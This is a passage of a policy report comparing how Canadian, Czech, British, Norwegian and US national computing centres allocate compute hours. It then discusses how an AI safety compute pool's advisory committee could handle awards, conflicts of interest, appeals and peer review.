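National computing centres seldom use just one of these formulas. They combine review scores, the size of the request and the group's record, and they change the rules when demand grows too large for them. Canada cuts almost every request so that most applicants get something. The Czech centre IT4Innovations used to make similar cuts, but now fills requests in full, starting with the best-ranked project, until the hours run out. The UK has separate routes for small and large projects and draws lots among proposals of similar quality. All of these centres serve science in general, so we can only infer how their methods would work for an AI safety pool.

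### Canada cuts almost every request

Faculty members in Canada apply each autumn through the Resource Allocation Competition for a year of computing on the national machines. Applications almost doubled, from 366 in 2016 to 702 in 2025. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, one of the competition's guiding principles is that all applicants share the difficulties that a shortage causes.

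Reviewers score each application out of 5, and a formula called a scaling function turns the score and the request into an award. *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022), a set of slides about the competition, explains the version for ordinary processors. The unit is the core-year, which is one processor core for one year. Requests at the time were about twice what the machines could supply. In the 2021 round, the steps were:

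1. Proposals that score below 3.0 get nothing.
2. The score becomes a percentile, which sets the basic award. A proposal that scores higher than 85% of the others keeps 85% of its request. The organisers can adjust this curve to fit the year's spread of scores.
3. The result goes through a progressive cut, in bands like those of an income tax. The first 100 core-years lose nothing, the part from 100 to 999 loses 24%, and anything from 1,000 upwards loses 38%.
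4. If the result is under 50 core-years, the formula raises it to 50. (Successful applicants who asked for slightly less than that got their full request.)

If a group requests 2,000 core-years and outscores 70% of the other applicants, its percentile reduces the request to 1,400. The first 100 of those are granted in full, the next 900 are reduced to 684 and the last 400 to 248, so the group receives 1,032 core-years, or 52% of its request. A group with the same score that requests 200 receives about 130, or 65%.

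The slides include a table of requests and awards. These pairs have equal scores but very different sizes:

| Score | Smaller request | Award | Larger request | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 225 | 158 (70%) | 2,700 | 1,300 (48%) |
| 3.7 | 428 | 204 (48%) | 1,900 | 724 (38%) |
| 3.1 | 321 | 116 (36%) | 1,050 | 187 (18%) |
| 3.0 | 309 | 115 (37%) | 1,900 | 230 (12%) |

At a score of 4.0, a request 12 times as large received about eight times as much computing. At 3.0, a request six times as large received only twice as much.

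The bands exactly match the awards to the strongest proposals. A request for 230 core-years that scored 4.8 received 199, which is 100 plus 76% of the remaining 130. The match is less exact at lower scores. The two proposals that scored 4.0 should have the same percentile, but their awards imply percentiles of about 78% and 68%. The slides also describe an optional bonus for small requests with low scores, and something like it probably affected these awards.

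Protecting small requests from cuts takes very little computing time. In 2021, 31.8% of applications asked for less than 100 core-years, and together they made up 1.3% of the total requested. Halving them all would have freed less than 1% of that total. The 16.6% of applications in the top band made up 71.7% of it, so any real saving had to come from them. A safety pool would probably have a similar pattern, with a few training projects asking for most of the hours.

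The formula gives large experiments a much smaller share of what they request. A group that needs 1,900 core-years and scores 3.7, which counts as good on the current scale, gets 38% of them, or 724 core-years. If the project has a minimum useful scale, that allocation may be wasted, since the group can't finish and nobody else can use the computing time.

A group can also get more computing time by exaggerating its request. According to the slides, the larger of two requests with the same score always gets the larger award. If the group in the example above asked for 50% more, 3,000 core-years instead of 2,000, its award would rise by 42%, from 1,032 to 1,466, unless the technical reviewers noticed and its score fell.

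The formula reduces the effect of unreliable reviewing, because a group with a slightly unlucky score gets a slightly smaller award, where a strict ranking might give it nothing. But percentiles magnify small differences when many proposals have similar scores, because a tenth of a point can move a proposal past many others.

Canada continued to cut requests after its processor shortage ended. In 2025 its clusters had 700,192 core-years of capacity and groups requested only 491,353, but the Alliance awarded 84% of what they requested. It used a milder version of the formula and lowered the minimum score to 2.1. The cuts did little harm because groups could use the spare processors anyway, but a safety pool should state in its rules that it will stop cutting requests when their total fits within capacity.

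### Canada's GPUs

GPUs are much scarcer. The Alliance measures them in reference units, which allow for differences between chips.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Units requested | 23,990 | 43,862 |
| Units available | 6,164 | 19,475 |
| Units awarded | 5,022 | 13,673 |
| Share of requests filled | 21% | 31% |

Supply tripled in a year, but requests nearly doubled, so most of what groups asked for still went unfilled. Some of the new requests may have come from groups that hadn't applied while their chances were poor, and some may have been padding. Either way, a funder that plans to end a shortage by doubling its pool should expect the claims to grow too. (An earlier report from the Digital Research Alliance of Canada gave the 2024 capacity as 4,237 units, which is less than the awards for that year, so the comparison is a little shaky.)

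If the Alliance had awarded all of its GPU capacity in 2025, it could have filled 44% of requests. But groups without an award can use the spare machines, and the Alliance says many of them get at least as much computing as the smallest award would give them. To do this, they keep jobs in the queue, accept longer waits and run short, small jobs.

The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC FAQ* explains that a compute award is in effect a priority in the queue, so it limits a group less strictly than a fixed quota would. Heavy recent use lowers that priority, as on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, but the effect gradually fades after some weeks of lighter use. A group whose request the Alliance cut by two-thirds can therefore still get more done in a month when demand is low. This helps an interpretability group with many short jobs much more than a group that needs 64 GPUs at once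 for three weeks.

The Alliance bases GPU awards on the application's score and technical justification, and on the group's previous GPU use, research area and size. It gives no weights for these factors, so applicants can't tell how much a larger team or a better record would help. The research area factor is particularly awkward because it lets allocators favour one field over another without saying by how much. According to Alliance Doc, reviewers also expect groups with large requests to have research funding, which works against the groups a safety pool is meant to help.

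The Digital Research Alliance of Canada says that most applicants have trouble estimating how many GPUs they need, ask for too many and then underuse them. It gave nearly the same warning in its results for 2021, when requests for GPUs on the Béluga cluster came to 3.5 times its capacity. The problem seems to have persisted despite four years of advice to try the GPUs and talk to staff before applying.

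Groups may also pad their requests because they expect cuts. If a group needs 100 units and expects to get 31% of its request, it has to ask for 323, because asking for 100 would get it only 31. The Alliance has logs of every job, so it could find out how much of the excess is padding by comparing what each group requested, received and used. No published comparison of this kind has been found, nor has any study of how many projects had to shrink or stop because of the cuts.

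Renewal rules give groups another reason to inflate their first request. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide* doesn't let groups that renew with a short progress report increase their request for processors or GPUs. A group that expects to grow must either write a full application each year or ask for more than it needs in the first one.

The 2025 figures are no longer the newest, as the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Annual Reports* now lists results for 2026 too. According to the guide for the 2026 round, the Alliance still scales requests every year based on their scores and the balance of supply and demand.

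### The Czech centre: in full or not at all

IT4Innovations changed its rules because rising demand had led to large cuts in everyone's awards. It now ranks projects by their final score and fills requests from the top of the list until it runs out of capacity, so the remaining projects get nothing.

The final score has three parts. For the first, two independent reviewers each give up to 15 points, and the centre divides the total by 30. For the second, the centre divides the group's registered publications by its completed projects over three years and caps the result at 1. The third is utilisation, the fraction of its earlier awards that the group used, weighted for the size of the awards and the speed of the machines.

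final score = (review points ÷ 30 + publications per project) ÷ 2 × utilisation

Here are two invented groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Review points | 24 of 30 = 0.80 | 27 of 30 = 0.90 |
| Publications per project | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.775 | 0.700 |
| Utilisation | 90% | 95% |
| Final score | 0.698 | 0.665 |

The second group has the better proposal but ranks lower because it has published less.

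Utilisation has a large effect because it multiplies everything else. If the first group had used 80% of its hours instead of 90%, its final score would have dropped to 0.62. To make up for that, it would have needed almost six more points from the reviewers, for a total of 29.8 out of 30.

This gives groups a good reason to request only what they need. If a group needs 100,000 hours but asks for 150,000 and gets them, it will use two-thirds of its award, and its score in later rounds will be one-third lower. Groups also don't need to pad their requests, because the centre doesn't normally cut them. The weakness of any reward for past use is that a group that answers its question early and stops does worse than one that uses the rest of its award on pointless jobs.

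Counting publications suits ordinary science better than safety work. A group might spend its computing hours testing a company's unreleased model and report a dangerous flaw privately to the developer. Unless the group can register that report as a publication, its score falls as if the project had failed. A safety pool that used the formula would have to count confidential reports and well-run experiments with negative results.

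IT4Innovations gives users with no history the average value for publications rather than zero. It also exempts the smallest requests, up to a combined 10% of the total amount requested, from scientific review. The centre gives these requests only a technical check and assigns them the average score of the reviewed projects.

The exemption saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it doesn't guarantee anyone hours. A new group with a small request gets an average review score and an average publication record, so it ranks near the middle. If the centre can fill only the top third of requests, the group gets nothing and has no way to show that its idea is better than average. Reserving some hours for exempt requests would fix this, and it wouldn't take many because the requests are so small.

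For a large experiment, the Czech rule is better than the Canadian one if the project ranks high enough, because a successful project gets all the GPUs it planned for. But the rule treats a request for several kinds of resource as one package. If a project needs mostly ordinary processors and a few GPUs, and the GPUs have run out, it can be refused the processors too. Applicants therefore have a reason to leave out any scarce resource they can do without.

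The committee reserves the right to decide otherwise or change the method. The notice includes no success rates or comparison of results before and after the change, so we don't know whether the new winners have achieved more than the larger number of groups that received partial awards.

### Several ways into the UK's machines

Applicants in the UK choose a route according to the size of their project. UKRI, the national research funder, runs the routes with a government department, and staff from both make the final decision.

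| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | How UKRI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Short staff review, partial draw |
| Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 | 3 months | Short staff review |
| Innovator, closed in January 2026 | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Review by other applicants, partial draw |
| AI open access, closed in July 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Review by other applicants, partial draw |

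There have also been one-off calls, such as AI for Science, and Sovereign AI offers computing time to a few AI companies that it considers strategically significant.

The Gateway route is the easiest for a small group to use. UKRI awards hours every two weeks and aims to give successful applicants access within a month, according to its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Staff sort applications into three tiers. Top-tier applications come first, with priority for people who have never used the machines. If there are still too many applications for the hours available, UKRI draws lots. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again with a draw if necessary.

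Because every Gateway award is about the same size, a group gains nothing by exaggerating its needs, but it might gain by splitting its work across several applications. UKRI sets no limit on applications from one researcher as long as each can stand alone. Six successful ones would total 60,000 hours, more than the minimum award on the larger routes.

A Gateway project that has used over 90% of its hours can also get a single 50% top-up, if it has enough time left to use the extra hours. A full award would grow from 10,000 hours to 15,000. The Rapid Access route has the same rule, and UKRI aims to give firms on that route access within two weeks of applying. Some of this speed comes from automation. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* says that the portal sets up accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of approval, so nearly all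 of the wait is for review.

### Proving it first

On the Innovator route, UKRI held back part of the award until a group had shown that it could use the machines. Applicants were supposed to have used a smaller award already. If they hadn't, the first month of the new award served as a test. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* gives the use of at least 10,000 GPU-hours by the project as an example of the evidence it wanted.

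Staged release protects the pool from groups that ask for 150,000 hours and then can't get their software to run. It also lets newcomers without a track record earn a large award. But consumption is a crude test, because it can favour wasteful groups over efficient ones. Using 10,000 hours in a month means keeping about 14 GPUs busy around the clock. An interpretability researcher who works with a loaded model eight hours a day, 21 days a month, would need about 60 GPUs to reach that figure. For a safety pool, computing staff could instead ask for a working pilot and a measured speed, which would take far fewer hours.

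UKRI changed how it would judge applications to this route while preparing the round. In early November, UKRI (2025) promised two reviewers from the AI and high-performance computing community. By 8 December, with the deadline set for 16 January, it had announced that applicants would review each other. UKRI had reserved the right to modify the process, but a change this close to a deadline leaves groups unsure what kind of reader they are writing for.

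### The 2026 open call

The largest recent competition was UKRI's *AI open access call* (2026), which offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of what the machine could deliver in a year of continuous use. The full amount was enough for 160 projects at the minimum of 50,000 GPU-hours each, or five at the maximum of 1.4 million. A project of the maximum size could keep about 160 GPUs running for a year.

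Each applicant agreed to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who didn't finish on time lost their own chance of an award. According to *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026), reviewers gave one to five stars, and two stars meant a proposal wasn't competitive enough. To keep applicants from marking down their rivals, UKRI divided them into pools with separate budgets and had each person review proposals from a pool other than their own. UKRI's *Innovator route DPR guidance* (2025) describes the same safeguard for the earlier route.

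Separate budgets make very large projects harder to accommodate. If, for illustration, a budget of 8 million hours were split into four equal pools, each would have 2 million. A request for 1.4 million hours would take 70% of its pool, compared with 17.5% of the whole budget. Approving it would leave only 600,000 hours for all the other projects in that pool, however good they were.

UKRI then sorted proposals into three tiers and allocated hours from the top tier down, drawing lots where necessary. Unlike the Gateway route, the open call gave first-time users no priority, and previous use of GPUs was one of the criteria. UKRI drew lots only among proposals that had passed a quality threshold, which fits the evidence that reviewers can't reliably distinguish between good proposals. The guidance doesn't define the boundaries between tiers or cover what happens when UKRI draws a project that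 is too big for the remaining hours. The largest permitted request was 28 times the smallest, so this was likely to happen.

Winners also had to accept usage quotas over the life of the project, which should prevent a rush at the end. UKRI can pause any project to make room for urgent national work, and promises to reschedule the paused project. A group planning one long training run would therefore need to save its progress often.

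We found no success rates or research results for any of these routes. The UK rules are detailed enough to copy, but nobody outside UKRI can yet tell whether the draws, quotas or staged awards have worked.

### Where does this leave safety research?

The open call had six priority areas: AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety was not among them. An earlier pilot call, the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), also left it out, though its list included fundamental AI research, as well as defence and national security.

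A safety group could still have applied under AI for scientific discovery, which covered new algorithms and software tools, arguably including a method for detecting deception in models. But fit with the priority areas was one of the criteria, and the other applicants doing the scoring might well have been materials scientists or cancer researchers, who would have had no particular reason to rate a safety project highly.

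The Gateway route is more open to safety research. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks or explain their decisions, and methods that detect and reduce bias. Much safety research fits that description. But the award is small. Even with a top-up, it comes to 15,000 GPU-hours, slightly less than the 15,632 that *Deep Ignorance* reported for training just one of its models.

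Larger UK routes are not always available. In the summer of 2026, Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* listed the open call as well as the two small routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. By November, the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed guidance only for the two small ones. A group that had spent the autumn using a Gateway award to show what it could do would have found no larger route listed there.

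Independent nonprofits face a further obstacle. In the open call, only research organisations could do fundamental research. Other organisations had to present their work as a feasibility study, industrial research or experimental development, and pay part of the cost. For a small organisation, compute could make up at most 70% of eligible project costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and 45% for experimental development. If UKRI valued a group's hours at £100,000, the group would need a project costing at least £142,857 and would have to find the other £42,857 itself. This condition exists because of subsidy law, so a British safety set-aside would probably have to deal with it too.

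### The same five groups under each set of rules

The five groups from the previous section illustrate how much these systems differ. Each group claims between 100,000 and 800,000 hours from a pool of 800,000. In this example, the final ranking, from best to worst, is D, A, E, B, C.

The Canadian-style division assumes that the groups keep 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their claims, in that order. Everything above the first 100,000 hours is then cut by the same percentage, 57%, to make the awards fit. The Czech-style division fills claims down the list and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. For simplicity, it omits the exemption for small requests. The British-style division assumes that D is in the top tier and A, E and B are in the middle tier, and the funder skips any project too big for the remaining hours. The figures are in thousands of GPU-hours.

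| Group | Claim | Smallest useful amount | Canadian style | Czech style | British style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 600 | 500 | 316 | 600 | 600 |
| A | 100 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 100 if drawn before B |
| E | 800 | 300 | 264 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 150 | 80 | 0 | 200 if drawn before A |
| C | 300 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Under the Canadian style, every group gets an award, but only A gets enough to be useful. The other 720,000 hours go to groups that can't finish their experiments with them. This extreme result depends on the invented minimums. Many real projects can shrink, and in Canada a group can often top up its award from idle machines. But the example shows why people who run a pool and cut every request need to ask for minimums first.

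The Czech style produces two finished projects and leaves 100,000 spare hours, which the rules should assign to somebody. The British style also produces two, and gives B the same chance as A, although B ranks lower. If reviewers can't tell which of the two is better, this is fair to B and the pool loses nothing on average.

Under all three systems, some group could gain hours by exaggerating its needs, but which group depends on the system. If E doubled its claim under the Canadian style, its award would rise from 264,000 to 340,000 hours, with all the extra hours taken from D. Under the Czech and British styles, E would gain nothing, but D, at the top of the list, could claim 800,000 hours and take the whole pool. Technical review might catch that. If it didn't, and D used only the 600,000 hours it needed, the Czech centre's utilisation rule would cut D's score by a quarter in later rounds.

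## What should the advisory body decide, and who should sit on it?

An advisory body could choose a formula for calculating awards. It could instead score proposals and let a formula convert the scores into computing hours, or it could recommend each award itself. Each option gives members more discretion than the one before. Discretion lets them handle cases that no formula anticipates, but it also gives them more chances to favour their friends.

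### Three possible mandates

Even a committee that only chooses the formula can favor its members' own groups. In the example with five groups and 800,000 hours, group E gets 320,000 hours under the proportional rule and 175,000 under equal awards. A member from group E could gain the group 145,000 hours, worth about \$397,000 at the October market price, by arguing for the proportional rule. The committee should therefore choose the formula before the call opens and keep it for several rounds. Members from large labs will still guess which rule suits them, but they can't fit the rule to a particular set of claims.

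After that, the awards take no time and nobody can lobby for a bigger one. But the formula doesn't account for D's minimum of 500,000 hours, so D gets 175,000 and wastes them. The computing staff also still use discretion, less visibly, when they decide whether E needs 800,000 hours or 600,000, and they now have more influence over the awards than the committee does.

A committee that scores proposals can take quality into account. IT4Innovations publishes point scales for this in its *evaluation guidelines for institutional and community access applications*. Reviewers give up to five points for computational readiness, which includes whether the estimates are valid. Under equal awards with weights, doubling D's weight while the others stay at 1 would raise its award from 175,000 hours to 280,000, and anyone could trace the extra hours to the score. But members who know the formula can work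 back from the award they want to the score that produces it. The chair can make this harder by collecting all scores before anyone runs the calculation.

Only a committee that recommends each award can give D its 500,000 hours, or notice that two groups are planning the same experiment and ask them to share a run. But its meetings are long and its decisions are hard to check. If it recommends 300,000 hours for one group and 250,000 for another, outsiders can't tell whether the difference reflects the research or the influence of a persuasive member.

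A safety pool could reasonably vary the committee's mandate with the size of the request. Staff could approve very small awards, a formula could set medium-sized awards based on scores, and the committee could discuss only the few requests large enough to crowd out several others.

The funder or operator can overrule the advisory body. But if the funder can change individual awards, applicants will lobby it instead of writing better proposals. It is safer for the funder to approve the formula in advance, then either accept the whole list of awards or send it back with written reasons. This arrangement would need exceptions for legal problems such as sanctions or subsidy rules.

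### Norway lets the committee decide

Sigma2, the company responsible for Norway's national research computers, has a committee that makes the awards itself. The company's board appoints the members, who meet before each six-month period. Sigma2's *Guidelines for Resource Allocation on the National E-infrastructure*, which cover the period from October 2026, set out the procedure:

1. A technical working group comments on each request, including whether it is feasible and how efficient the software is.
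2. The committee considers scientific merit, need, feasibility, past use and publications. It can consult outside experts, and may send large proposals to them.
3. It makes the awards, and can cut a request or move a project to a different machine. At least five members must be present.
4. It produces a list of all proposals, with what each group asked for, what it got and a brief reason.

Staff can decide requests below 2% of the capacity that the committee controls on a machine. In a pool of 1,000,000 GPU-hours, that would be anything under 20,000. A group can't collect a large award in small pieces, because its extra awards within a period are added together, and the committee takes over when the total passes 2%.

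The board controls the committee only indirectly, by picking its members and receiving a yearly report with approval rates, usage figures and an assessment of future needs. The guidelines give the board no part in individual awards and contain no appeal procedure.

Sigma2's Resource Allocation Committee (RFK) has ten members for the three-year term that began in January 2026. All are scientists from fields that use the machines. Nine work at Sigma2's four partner universities, and the tenth works at SINTEF, a research institute. Their colleagues must often be among the applicants, so Norway relies on members to declare conflicts of interest.

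The fixed terms also bring less turnover than they seem to. Six of the ten members served on the previous committee, and two are in their third consecutive term. Experienced members are useful because they know which groups overestimate their needs every year, but a group that has annoyed one of them may wait a long time for a new reviewer. A limit of two terms, with a third of the seats changing each year, would keep most of the experience.

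Sigma2's allocation committee has a large workload. *Who decides how the national e-infrastructure resources are used?* (2022) reports that nearly 400 projects received resources in one period. If two members read each proposal, each member reads about 80 proposals, twice a year. The chair at the time said the committee couldn't do its work without the technical group. In a safety pool with 50 applications and nine members, each member would read only about 11 applications and could read them far more carefully.

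If the committee makes the final decision, a company that helps pay for the pool can't reverse an award. Many governments won't give up the formal decision over public money, but the rule that the funder must accept or return the whole list gives much of the same protection.

### The US separates judging from matching

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is still largely a pilot, led by the National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research. Other agencies and companies contribute machines, models and software. According to the slides *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), researchers can submit a short proposal at any time, and at least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round. Larger or more complex requests may get more reviewers.

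A matching committee, which includes a representative from every resource provider, then decides which machines or services each selected project will use. It can change both the resource and the amount, either because reviewers suggested it or because a resource has run out. Applicants hear the result within three months.

It makes sense for providers to sit on the advisory body because they know how full their machines are and what software runs on them. But the providers include Anthropic and OpenAI. If every provider has a seat, these companies can see proposals to study their own models and influence how much computing those projects get.

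As a safeguard, applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can ask the organisers to hide their proposals from non-government partners. This works for a group that wants to test an open-weight model on public GPUs, but not for one that needs to query a company's model through the pool, because the request has to go to the company. There is no sign that any company has blocked a project this way. A safety pool could still reduce the risk by giving provider representatives only a technical summary that lists the number of GPUs or tokens, the memory and the dates, and leaves out the research question and the applicants' names.

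### How safety lost its place in the US calls

The first call from the US NAIRR Pilot, in January 2024, emphasized "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with examples such as testing AI systems, making models easier to interpret and protecting them from attacks. Other topics were secondary. Later calls still included some of this work but gave it much less prominence.

| Date | Where safety stood |
|---|---|
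| January 2024 | The theme of the whole call |
| May 2024 | Part of one of 13 focus areas, together with reliability, security and privacy |
| January 2026 | Not named; one of six focus areas covers AI methods for scientific discovery together with interpretability, security and trust |

The second call, described in ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, opened on 6 May 2024, the same day that DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the winners of the first. This widening came eight months before the change of government in January 2025, so that change can't explain it. The widening was partly planned, since Dillon's *NAIRR Pilot Takes Flight with First Call for AI-Related Research Proposals* (2024) had already reported that an open call would probably follow in the spring.

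NSF's current goals for the resource are to speed up AI and AI-based discovery, train more people, increase the use of public and private resources, and "advance AI interpretability, security, and trust". Many safety groups can still apply under the last goal. An interpretability project fits it well, but a proposal to study how to keep control of a deceptive model would need careful wording.

Fit with the focus areas was the reviewers' first criterion in both 2024 and 2026. But the organisers have rewritten the list of focus areas, so reviewers can apply that criterion just as carefully and pick different research. The agreement that creates a safety pool should set its purpose for several years at a time and let the advisory body suggest topics only within that purpose.

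### The new operations centre

In September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, together with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will coordinate the providers, run the website where researchers apply, and train and support users. By the time of the announcement, the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners.

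Under the terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the pilot's existing teams, rather than the centre, review applications at first. The centre has 12 months to propose how it would handle allocation and user support, and any handover should be complete by 24 months. NSF's programme office has to approve the plan. The award is worth up to \$35 million over at most five years, and the centre can't use it to buy research machines or to run competitions to choose which machines join the resource.

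Both supercomputing centres already run machines that NAIRR users apply for. If the operations centre takes over allocation, it will manage requests for its own leaders' machines. This conflict seems fairly mild, because an operator mostly wants its machines busy with jobs that run well. But that preference could favour experienced groups over newcomers, so independent reviewers would still be worth keeping.

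The centre must also set up a user forum that elects its own chair and board, and NSF may create an advisory board for the whole programme. Neither would necessarily have any say over awards. Safety researchers who want the early focus back could ask for it through these bodies.

### When most of the experts are applicants

The usual answer to conflicts of interest is recusal, which means members neither discuss nor vote on proposals they have a stake in. The operator first has to define what counts as a stake. NRAO's *Conflicts and Confidentiality in the Review Process*, from the US national radio observatory, counts reviewers as potentially conflicted if they are on a proposal's team or work in the same department as its leader. The operator of a safety pool should also include recent co-authors, former students, and anyone who has shares in a company whose models the project would test.

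Recusal works well when each member has few conflicts. The National Academies' *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time* (2025), which reviewed requests for time on a machine for simulating molecules, names 12 committee members who stepped aside from a total of 14 proposals. Only one of those proposals had two members step aside. Publishing the list lets applicants check whether a member with a conflict failed to step aside.

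AI safety is a small field, so recusal could leave too few people to decide on some proposals. For example, a committee of ten might need five members for each decision. If each member had a conflict with 30% of the proposals, and conflicts fell at random, about two proposals in a round of 40 would have fewer than five eligible members. If each member had a conflict with half of the proposals, about 15 would.

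The members who stay may also favor applicants tied to their absent colleague. *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) studied 114 applications for fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council and found that applicants with a tie to a committee member got better scores than equally productive applicants without one. The council didn't let members score people they were tied to, so the other members had apparently raised their own scores for these applicants. *Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) looked at later applications for Swedish medical research funding and found that a tie to a reviewer still brought a bonus of about 15%.

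A fixed pool also gives applicants on the committee a stake in every other group's proposal, so it isn't enough for them to recuse themselves from their own. Suppose a member from group E leaves the room for E's proposal but stays for D's, and helps persuade the committee to reject it. Under equal awards, E's award then rises from 175,000 hours to 250,000.

The simplest way to prevent conflicts of interest is to bar members and their groups from applying while they serve. This hurts groups that depend on the pool, and some of the best people would refuse to serve. A milder rule lets members' groups apply but sends their proposals to a separate panel with its own small allotment of computing hours, so that members can't free up hours for their own groups by rejecting others.

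### Finding outsiders

A committee entirely of outsiders would avoid these conflicts but know less. Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so Li concluded that seeking impartial reviewers could lead to worse decisions. The balance may be different in AI safety, which has far fewer experts than medical research, but the result is a reason not to replace all the safety researchers with distinguished people from other fields.

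The committee can include safety researchers who aren't eligible for the pool. If the pool serves only British groups, these include researchers in Canada, Germany or the US, and most researchers who have retired or do purely theoretical work. People from computer security and statistics can judge much of an experiment's design. A committee of nine might have four ineligible safety researchers, three members from neighbouring fields and two specialists in large-scale computing. Foreign members would still have to declare joint work with applicants.

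Fixed terms gradually use up the available experts. If 60 people are senior enough for the four safety seats and nobody serves twice, the supply would last 45 years with three-year terms. If only a fifth of them are both ineligible to apply for computing and willing to serve, it would last nine years. By then more people should be senior enough, and the rules could let early members return after a break.

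### Companies that donate compute

AI companies bring conflicts of interest that ordinary academic rules don't cover. A company that donates to the pool can influence the committee even without a vote. If the committee hopes for another donation next year, it may avoid approving experiments that make the donor's models look bad, even if nobody asks it to.

Members' own ties to AI companies matter too. A former employee may still hold shares, and a young researcher may hope for a job. A member with shares in one company has a reason to reject a test of that company's model and to support a test of a competitor's. The declaration form should therefore ask about all the large AI companies, and a member with a financial stake in any of them should step aside from every proposal that tests a named company's model.

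Donations from several companies would make the committee less dependent on any one of them. Keeping the most sensitive projects off the donors' own machines would also help. If a company provides 400,000 hours of a 1,000,000-hour pool through its cloud service, its usage records could show when a group was testing the company's model and how heavily. The committee could run that project on the other 600,000 hours, but only if the agreement lets it choose which hours each project uses.

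Company staff know things the committee needs, such as how to run a large evaluation cheaply. They can answer written technical questions without attending the meeting or scoring proposals.

### Reasons and appeals

Publishing reasons makes favouritism harder, because a committee that has to explain each award in two sentences will notice when it can't justify one. Sigma2's list of requests, awards and brief reasons seems about the right length. Safety proposals may describe ways to make a model misbehave, so the public version might give only the criterion that decided the case, while the applicant gets the full explanation. The committee should also leave out the names of unsuccessful applicants unless they agree to be named, since a public rejection could hurt a small nonprofit's fundraising.

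An applicant should be able to appeal over a mistake in procedure, such as an undeclared conflict, a missing document or an arithmetic error. Appeals about merit are harder to justify, because reviewers disagree so much. In the NeurIPS experiment, where two committees reviewed the same papers, the second accepted about 15% of the papers that the first rejected. If 20 rejected groups appealed to a new panel that was about as consistent, three of them would probably win. If those three had each requested 50,000 hours, they would need another 150,000 in total. Their proposals might be no better than the other 17, so every rejected group would have a reason to appeal.

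People outside the committee should hear appeals quickly, because the computing hours expire. A person appointed by the funder and a specialist from another computing centre could probably settle most appeals within two weeks.

### Can applicants review each other?

If most experts are applicants, the operator could ask them to review each other's applications. UKRI has used this method, called distributed peer review, for the larger UK awards.

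Having applicants review each other's proposals spreads the work evenly. If forty applicants each review five proposals, they produce 200 reviews, or five per proposal, without outside reviewers. The requirement also makes people think before they apply, since applying commits them to several days of reading.

UKRI's *Additional Information* (2026) gives applicants three to four weeks to complete up to five reviews, and those who miss the deadline forfeit their own application. It recommends at least 250 words of feedback per proposal, which the proposal's applicant sees unedited but without the reviewer's name. Reviewers can decline a proposal because of a conflict of interest, but they will probably get another in its place, so claiming a conflict is unlikely to reduce their workload. They can't use AI tools to write their reviews because the proposals are confidential.

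Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. If four of five reviewers give a proposal the four stars it deserves and the fifth gives it one, its average drops to 3.4, which could easily keep it from winning an award. The temptation is greater when there are fewer applicants. An applicant who marks down five proposals can move up at most five places. That could lift someone from 23rd place into the winning group in a round with 40 applicants and 20 awards, but it would hardly ever matter in a round with over a thousand proposals.

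People do seem to give in to this temptation in the laboratory. In *Peer review and competition in the Art Exhibition Game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), participants made pictures and reviewed each other's work. When they competed for a limited prize, they gave more unfair reviews and agreed with each other less. However, the participants weren't scientists with reputations to protect, and they were playing for small sums.

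UKRI threatens to reject the applications of reviewers who give "consistently poor or unsubstantiated scores", but an honest reviewer could be assigned only weak proposals. If half of all proposals are weak and each reviewer gets five at random, the chance of this is 3%. In a round with 160 applicants, about five honest reviewers would have good reason to give only low scores. Before rejecting an application, UKRI should check whether the reviewer's comments justify the scores and what the other reviewers thought of the same proposals.

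### Rewarding reviewers who agree

In *Telescope Time Without Tears* (2009), the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed distributed review for telescopes. Each applicant ranks a small set of proposals from best to worst. The observatory converts the ranks into points and combines them into one overall ranking. To discourage dishonest reviewing, it then slightly moves up the proposals of applicants whose own rankings were close to the overall one.

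Suppose the overall ranking of five proposals is A, B, C, D, E, and a reviewer's disagreement is the total number of places by which their ranking differs from it. An honest reviewer agrees with the overall ranking exactly. A dishonest one puts A, the strongest rival, last, so their ranking is B, C, D, E, A. A is four places off and each of the others is one place off, for a total of eight. A completely reversed ranking would score 12, so if the bonus shrinks in proportion to disagreement, the dishonest reviewer loses two-thirds of it. Marking down A is worthwhile only if it helps the reviewer's own proposal by more than that.

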